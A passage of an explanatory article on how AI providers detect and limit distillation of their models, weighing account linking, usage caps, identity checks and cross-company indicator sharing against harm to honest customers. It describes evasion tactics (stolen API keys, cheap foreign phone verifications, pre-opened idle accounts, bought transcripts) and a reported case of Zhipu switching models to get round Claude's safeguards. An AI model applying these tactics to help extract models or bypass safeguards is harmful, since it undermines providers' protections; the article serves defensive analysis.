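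Similar content is a poor second trait for linking accounts. Khilar's detector for groups of similar accounts flagged harmless evaluations about as often as distillation. A shared payment method together with synchronised timing is better evidence, although several employees of one company could easily match on both.

Even a correctly identified network can contain people who aren't extracting anything. Some are customers of a proxy service who only want to use Claude, though they may be breaking the operator's rules on resale or location. Others don't know they are involved. Anthropic says proxy services often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, so banning every account in the network would also cut off the victims of the theft. The operator can instead replace a stolen key and leave the company's account open.

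Anthropic says it now tries to attribute suspicious proxy accounts to a specific organisation and act against all of them together, instead of banning them one by one. Attribution can be difficult when companies share suppliers. Some of the accounts in Alibaba's second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. This difficulty matters a lot when the operator publicly names a company, but little for a rate limit, which can apply to the whole network whoever is behind it.

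### Caps on total use

OWASP recommends a cap on total use, which can be applied without knowing which accounts are linked, but even a very large campaign may be too small to reach it. The campaign in Anthropic's June letter averaged 640,000 exchanges a day, which would be 0.6% of the traffic on a service that handles 100 million exchanges a day.

This idea can work better if the operator caps only one category of use. Suppose accounts less than a week old normally send 2 million of those 100 million requests. If the same 640,000 exchanges all came from new accounts, they would raise that category's traffic by 32%. The operator could then lower the limits on all new accounts for a few days.

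This rule doesn't treat unrelated accounts as one user, but it restricts every honest newcomer during an attack. A start-up that launches its product that week may be unable to serve its customers. The attacker can also open accounts in advance and leave them idle for a week, which takes some planning and very little money. A category cap seems more useful as an alarm that prompts the operator to look for linked accounts than as a limit.

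### Costlier sign-up and identity checks

Differences between countries in the Cambridge index show that registration rules can affect prices. A Japanese verification costs about 49 times as much as a British one, and the researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to photo ID rules.

The higher price of Japanese numbers only helps an operator if the attacker has to use one. If the operator accepts British numbers from anyone, the attacker can pay ten cents for a British number instead. The University of Cambridge reports that when Russia banned people from registering accounts on behalf of others, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications but kept selling those for other countries.

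Operators can also raise the price of accounts themselves by asking for identity documents. If a convincing false identity cost $20 (an invented figure), 24,000 accounts would cost $480,000 instead of the $6,200 for American text messages. By the time of its February report, Anthropic had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it said fraudsters exploited most often. By September it could demand proof of identity when its systems detected signs of activity such as unauthorised resale or use from an unsupported country. It bans accounts that fail this check.

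These checks exclude some people who have done nothing wrong. Someone may have no passport, a card in a relative's name, or a good reason not to give an AI company a copy of an identity document. If 3% of honest customers can't or won't pass, an operator that checks everyone loses 30,000 customers for every million honest sign-ups. If it checks only the 1% that look suspicious, it loses about 300, provided that people who struggle with the check don't look more suspicious than average. That assumption may be too optimistic, since a refugee with a prepaid card and a borrowed phone could easily look suspicious and then fail the check.

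A check at sign-up also doesn't verify who uses the account later. A real person can pass it and then sell the login to a proxy service, and someone who steals a company's API key doesn't need to sign up.

### Sharing indicators between companies

An attacker that finds one provider too difficult can try another. Anthropic describes a case in which the Chinese company Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity abilities from Claude Fable, one of Anthropic's strongest models. Zhipu gave up on Fable after its safeguards interfered, and Zhipu's employees switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because they considered the safeguards on those models weaker. The evidence for this is Anthropic's own account, and the case concerns safeguards in the model rather than rate limits, but attackers would have the same reason to avoid a provider with strict limits.

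Companies can respond by sharing signs of a known proxy network, such as its addresses, payment details or request patterns. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. According to Music Business Worldwide, which cites Bloomberg, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts that break their terms of service. Anthropic has asked Congress to make this easier because it believes antitrust rules hinder such sharing between American companies.

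Antitrust law is partly meant to stop competitors from agreeing not to serve someone. A provider that wrongly bans a small rival does limited harm if the rival can buy from another provider. If three providers act on the same list, the rival may lose access to most of the leading models. Suppose one company shares 1,000 indicators and 50 of them belong to innocent customers. If the other two companies block automatically, those 50 customers would lose three suppliers because of one company's mistake and would have to appeal to each separately.

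It is safer for a company to investigate a shared indicator than to block accounts because of it. The company can check whether its own records support the suspicion. The sender can help by stating how confident it is, when it last saw the activity and when the indicator should expire, since proxy networks change addresses and cards quickly. The sender should also leave out customers' prompts, which other companies rarely need in order to recognise a network.

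Sharing doesn't cover providers outside the arrangement, and some harvesters don't need accounts of their own. Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Intermediaries such as apps and routing services had recorded the conversations while relaying them. The prompts came from ordinary users who asked for what they needed and stayed within their limits.
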